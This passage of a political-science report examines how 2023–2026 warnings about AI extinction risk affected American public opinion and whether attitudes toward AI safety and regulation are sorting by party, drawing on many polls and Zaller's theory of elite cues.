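No study seems to have isolated the effect of the 2023 statements on the public. Researchers would have had to control who saw them, or interview the same people immediately before and after. YouGov's second April poll came closest for the pause letter, by randomly assigning 1,000 people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause.

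| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Mentions the letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| Also mentions critics' arguments | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per version, the margin of error on each difference was seven or eight points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Many respondents may also have already known about the letter, and the question measured support for a policy rather than fear of extinction.

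Mitts and Raviv (2024) examined elite cues about AI more directly in a larger project, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They analysed American news coverage, then ran an experiment within a representative survey. They randomly varied each message's content and source, so the effect of an argument can be separated from the effect of the person making it. They measured support for regulating AI through both questions and tasks closer to real behaviour. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. None was about extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether the 2023 statements changed public opinion.

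Sustained argument may have more effect than a headline. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and Kestin raised counterarguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs.

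This is consistent with Zaller's theory, which predicts that aware people change most when they are more likely to receive the message. Here everyone in the room received it, so people with few existing considerations should have changed most, and they did. However, the study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Some may also have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey.

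### Doubts from within the movement

Some campaigners who take catastrophic AI risk seriously think the warnings failed to mobilize people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and the May statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. But search data measure curiosity, and people can believe a warning they hear on television without looking it up.

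In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

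The study tested only three messages per theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Forced choices also show only which messages people prefer. A warning about extinction could come last and still increase someone's concern, so the study is better evidence about how to run a campaign than about what people believe.

The researchers had a stake in that campaign. Two worked for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to raise public concern about AI. One worked for the communications agency Blue State and another for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to persuade other advocates to talk about jobs and children.

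### Widespread concern, low priority

By September 2026, many more Americans expressed concern about human survival. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll that month, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

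Both polls followed new warnings from the industry or about AI agents acting outside human control. The gap between YouGov's 43% in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% isn't good evidence that the warnings changed public opinion, because the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to accept than the possibility in YouGov's question that it "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), so the 73% may include many who fear human misuse most.

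Concern about extinction has not made AI a leading political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but a quarter of all voters thought this and still did not place AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters placed it there.

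These figures imply that about 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Both estimates are approximate because of rounding, but the belief seems to have had little effect on which issues people put first.

Part of the explanation may be that people expect the threat to be distant. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with 22% within fifty. Someone who expects a disaster in 2070 can reasonably care more about this year's rent. In Zaller's model, the question itself also matters, because a question about extinction supplies the consideration people need to answer it, while a question about national priorities leaves them to weigh AI against prices, health care and other concerns. Some respondents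 may also call extinction "likely" without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger from AI will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Politicians have the same difficulty predicting what Zaller calls latent opinion.

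## Are attitudes to AI safety sorting by party?

By 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about AI companies and President Trump's handling of AI, but much less about whether AI is dangerous. The party gap on regulation fell in between and depended heavily on the question asked.

### The prediction and the climate precedent

Partisan sorting occurs when people's opinions on an issue increasingly align with their party. It does not require anyone to hold extreme views. Suppose 60% of each party want stricter AI rules one year, and 75% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans want them the next. Opinion has sorted by party, although total support is still 60% if the parties are the same size.

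Zaller's polarization effect implies that once party leaders divide over AI, the views of politically aware partisans should diverge before those of less aware ones. Zaller did not make this prediction himself.

Climate change is a precedent for partisan division over a risk that scientists identified. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, compared American polls with news coverage from 1986 to 2014 and found that cues from Democratic elites were associated with Republican scepticism about climate change. In Zaller's terms, a Democratic endorsement gives an aware Republican the information needed to resist the message. However, the polling evidence is a correlation, and Democrats may have spoken up more when the issue was already becoming contentious.

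If AI followed the same path, Republicans could become less worried because Democrats had taken up AI safety, even if Republican leaders said nothing. Similarly, a Republican president's enthusiasm for AI could make Democrats more wary.

### Mixed messages from Republicans

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to override state AI laws by adding a measure to must-pass bills, but failed both times. Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that campaigned against overriding state laws.

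On 14 September 2026, shortly after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, reports that Trump blamed Democrats for the backlash. This made his remark an unusually direct party cue.

Other prominent Republicans disagreed with Trump. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed overriding state laws, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri described AI as a threat to working people. An attentive Republican could therefore hear politicians in her own party argue both for and against regulation.

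Many Republicans had no clear idea of Trump's position, and people cannot follow or resist a cue they have not received. *Trump and AI*, a poll that names no sponsor, interviewed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 42% thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were not sure. Although 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% had no opinion of it.

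Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue either. Fox News found in April 2026 that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% preferred Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found a small Republican lead (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Given the option in July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

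### The widest gaps: companies and leaders

Sorting by party is clearest in attitudes to AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only one point. Earlier in the year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Cue theory could plausibly explain the small gap, since Republicans heard their president praise the industry but quarrel with this company. But Anthropic may also have appealed to both parties for other reasons, and the pollsters did not ask respondents whether they had heard about the dispute.

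Age can explain only a little of Democrats' greater pessimism, although Axios suggests that it partly reflects the worries of younger voters, who lean left. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, a gap of eight points. The widest difference between generations on a similar question was nine points. For age alone to produce the party gap, nearly all Democrats would have to come from the most worried generation and nearly all Republicans from the least worried.

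The gap between the parties is even wider when a question names politicians. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. Few respondents can have known what Harris would have done about AI. Their answers were similar for the economy (84% and 9%), so most were probably expressing a general view of the two politicians.

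### Smaller gaps on risk

Recent changes in concern about AI suggest that party influences attitudes, even though Republicans and Democrats are now about equally concerned. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025, the Republican figure had fallen to 50% and the Democratic figure had risen to 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

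If partisans were responding to a Republican president who promoted AI, one would expect Republicans and Democrats to move in opposite directions, as they did. The gap closed only because Republicans had started out more worried. Bisgaard and Slothuus found the same kind of narrowing in Denmark. But Pew did not measure what respondents had heard about either party's position, and the shift may have begun before Trump returned to office.

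A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey from October 2025 also found almost no difference between the parties on risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The parties differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported, but answers to that question also reflect older disagreements about public spending.

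Politico's September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 adults showed a modest partisan gap on extinction risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The 17% who were almost certain of it were evenly split between the two groups. Pew and Wisconsin asked about different risks, so the three polls cannot show that a gap is opening. They do show that most Trump voters took the danger seriously while Trump was dismissing it.

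### China and the pace of development

Politico found more disagreement about what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% thought AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. In contrast, 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful systems because of the potential benefits.

Competition with China may explain part of the difference. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the same poll found Americans divided over whether the United States should slow down if it might fall behind, and that Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A Trump voter can therefore fear AI and still oppose a pause because they think a Chinese lead would be worse.

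Fox News found a similar contrast in May. Large majorities of both parties, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, wanted to put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Jacobson and colleagues wrote that partisan conflict can be triggered when a new issue is attached to an established policy area, and the link to foreign policy may be having that effect here.

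However, older considerations about China do not always outweigh caution. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters, including majorities of all the main groups, preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

### Regulation: a gap that depends on the question

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times.

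| View | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

Democrats were more than 20 points more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but most Republicans wanted it too. The parties did not move further apart on any of the three questions. The rise in Republican support for regulation is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres is not. Republicans turned against local data centres at least as quickly as Democrats did, despite Trump's support for the AI industry.

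In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about several forms of regulation. Its *AI Toplines* shows that the party gap varied with the form of regulation.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review similar to that for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems, instead of no regulation | 73% | 56% |
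| Bill in Congress requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review under an executive order that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% |
| Government testing before release, as already arranged with AI companies | 56% | 65% |

The last two questions linked safety testing to Trump's administration, which could explain why Republicans supported it at least as much as Democrats did. But the parties also agreed about the bill in Congress, and that question did not mention the White House. The format may also matter, since the first two questions made people choose between two approaches, while the other three asked them to support or oppose a single proposal after reading arguments on both sides.

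AIPI did not assign the wordings at random, so its poll cannot distinguish between these explanations. The party samples were also small, at around 350 people each, which gives each party difference a margin of error of about ten points. The 12-point gap on drug-style review is probably real, but the nine-point Republican lead on government testing may not be.

Trust in the regulator is separate from support for regulation, since a Democrat could want strict rules but doubt that Trump's administration would write good ones. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted.

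### Did the "hoax" remark change opinion?

To measure the effect of Trump's remark, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question before and after 14 September, and record who had heard the remark. None of these polls did this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had a suitable panel, but it finished its second round of interviews eight weeks too early.

The best evidence from after Trump's remark is an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But majorities in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The roughly 25-point gap on speed is large, but there is no earlier result on the same question to show how much of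 it came from the remark.

In Quinnipiac University Poll results published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from when the poll asked the same question in March. Opinion within the parties can shift even when the national figure is stable, as happened in Pew's surveys between 2023 and 2025.

Testing Zaller's more specific prediction, that politically aware partisans separate first, requires answers broken down by party and awareness together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how much they had heard about AI, but reported their answers by party, age and AI use separately, so its figures cannot show whether attentive Democrats and Republicans are further apart than inattentive ones. Having heard about AI is also different from knowing about politics. A daily chatbot user may know a lot about the technology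 without knowing about Hawley's disagreement with Trump.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems with an experiment that tells randomly chosen participants which party supports an AI policy, then asks all participants their opinion of it. Toscano and Stone ran a related experiment as part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether the position would make people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. This measures how opinions about AI might affect votes, but not whether a party's position changes those opinions.

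### Why has opinion on risk sorted so little?

Divided Republican leadership is the explanation closest to Zaller's model. If politically aware Republicans hear Trump dismiss the danger and other conservatives warn about it, they store considerations on both sides, and the model would predict little overall movement, even among the most attentive. Respondents' confusion in September over Trump's priorities supports this account, although some may simply not have been following the issue.

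Distrust of AI companies may also weaken Trump's message. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Joshua Robison, a political scientist who studies party cues, has found that such cues have less influence when people suspect lobbying. Trump's critics had grounds for suspicion, because he had chosen the AI investor David Sacks to help write his national framework. Republicans who think the industry is behind a policy may discount their party's endorsement of it. This applies Robison's finding to a new case, and the AI polls did not ask Republicans whether they suspected lobbying.

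Direct experience could also keep the parties' views similar, because Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally often. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used it in the past month. Among all respondents, 54% of non-users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If using AI changes people's views, it should do so in both parties. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the comparison does not show that using it makes people less worried.

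Data centres are a better example of experience competing with party cues, because residents can see a building site or worry about their electricity bills without prompting from politicians. Attitudes to data centres are a poor guide to opinion on catastrophic risk, which people cannot observe in the same way.

Politicians may also be following voters. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a strong Trump supporter in a tight race for re-election, reversed his position and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits, according to *Trump's adamant AI stance*, a column on AI and data centres by Leubsdorf (2026). Voters may reward such reversals. In Toscano and Stone's experiment, Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Nationally, Trump voters were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan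 and Louisiana strongly opposed such candidates.

Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the two researchers' institute had taken a side in the dispute. Still, their results fit Zaller's later view that politicians try to anticipate what voters will punish. If Republican leaders are doing this on AI, they agree with Republican voters partly because they expect to be punished for disagreeing, and a poll taken afterwards would make it look as if the voters had taken cues from the leaders.

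### The case that sorting has already begun

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues take a less reassuring view in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used patterns in the answers to identify four groups with different beliefs about who would gain and who would lose.

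According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), these beliefs already aligned with political preferences. They also predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred measures to slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

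This is strong evidence that AI is not politically neutral, but it concerns the economy more than safety. People can disagree about whether AI will take jobs and still agree that someone must be able to switch it off. The party alignment also may not have come from party cues. Someone who distrusts big business has a reason to expect companies to replace workers with AI, whatever her party's leaders say. In Zaller's model, party messages later build on such predispositions, so opinions about safety could sort quickly if a party persuaded its supporters that safety rules were about who wins and loses from AI.
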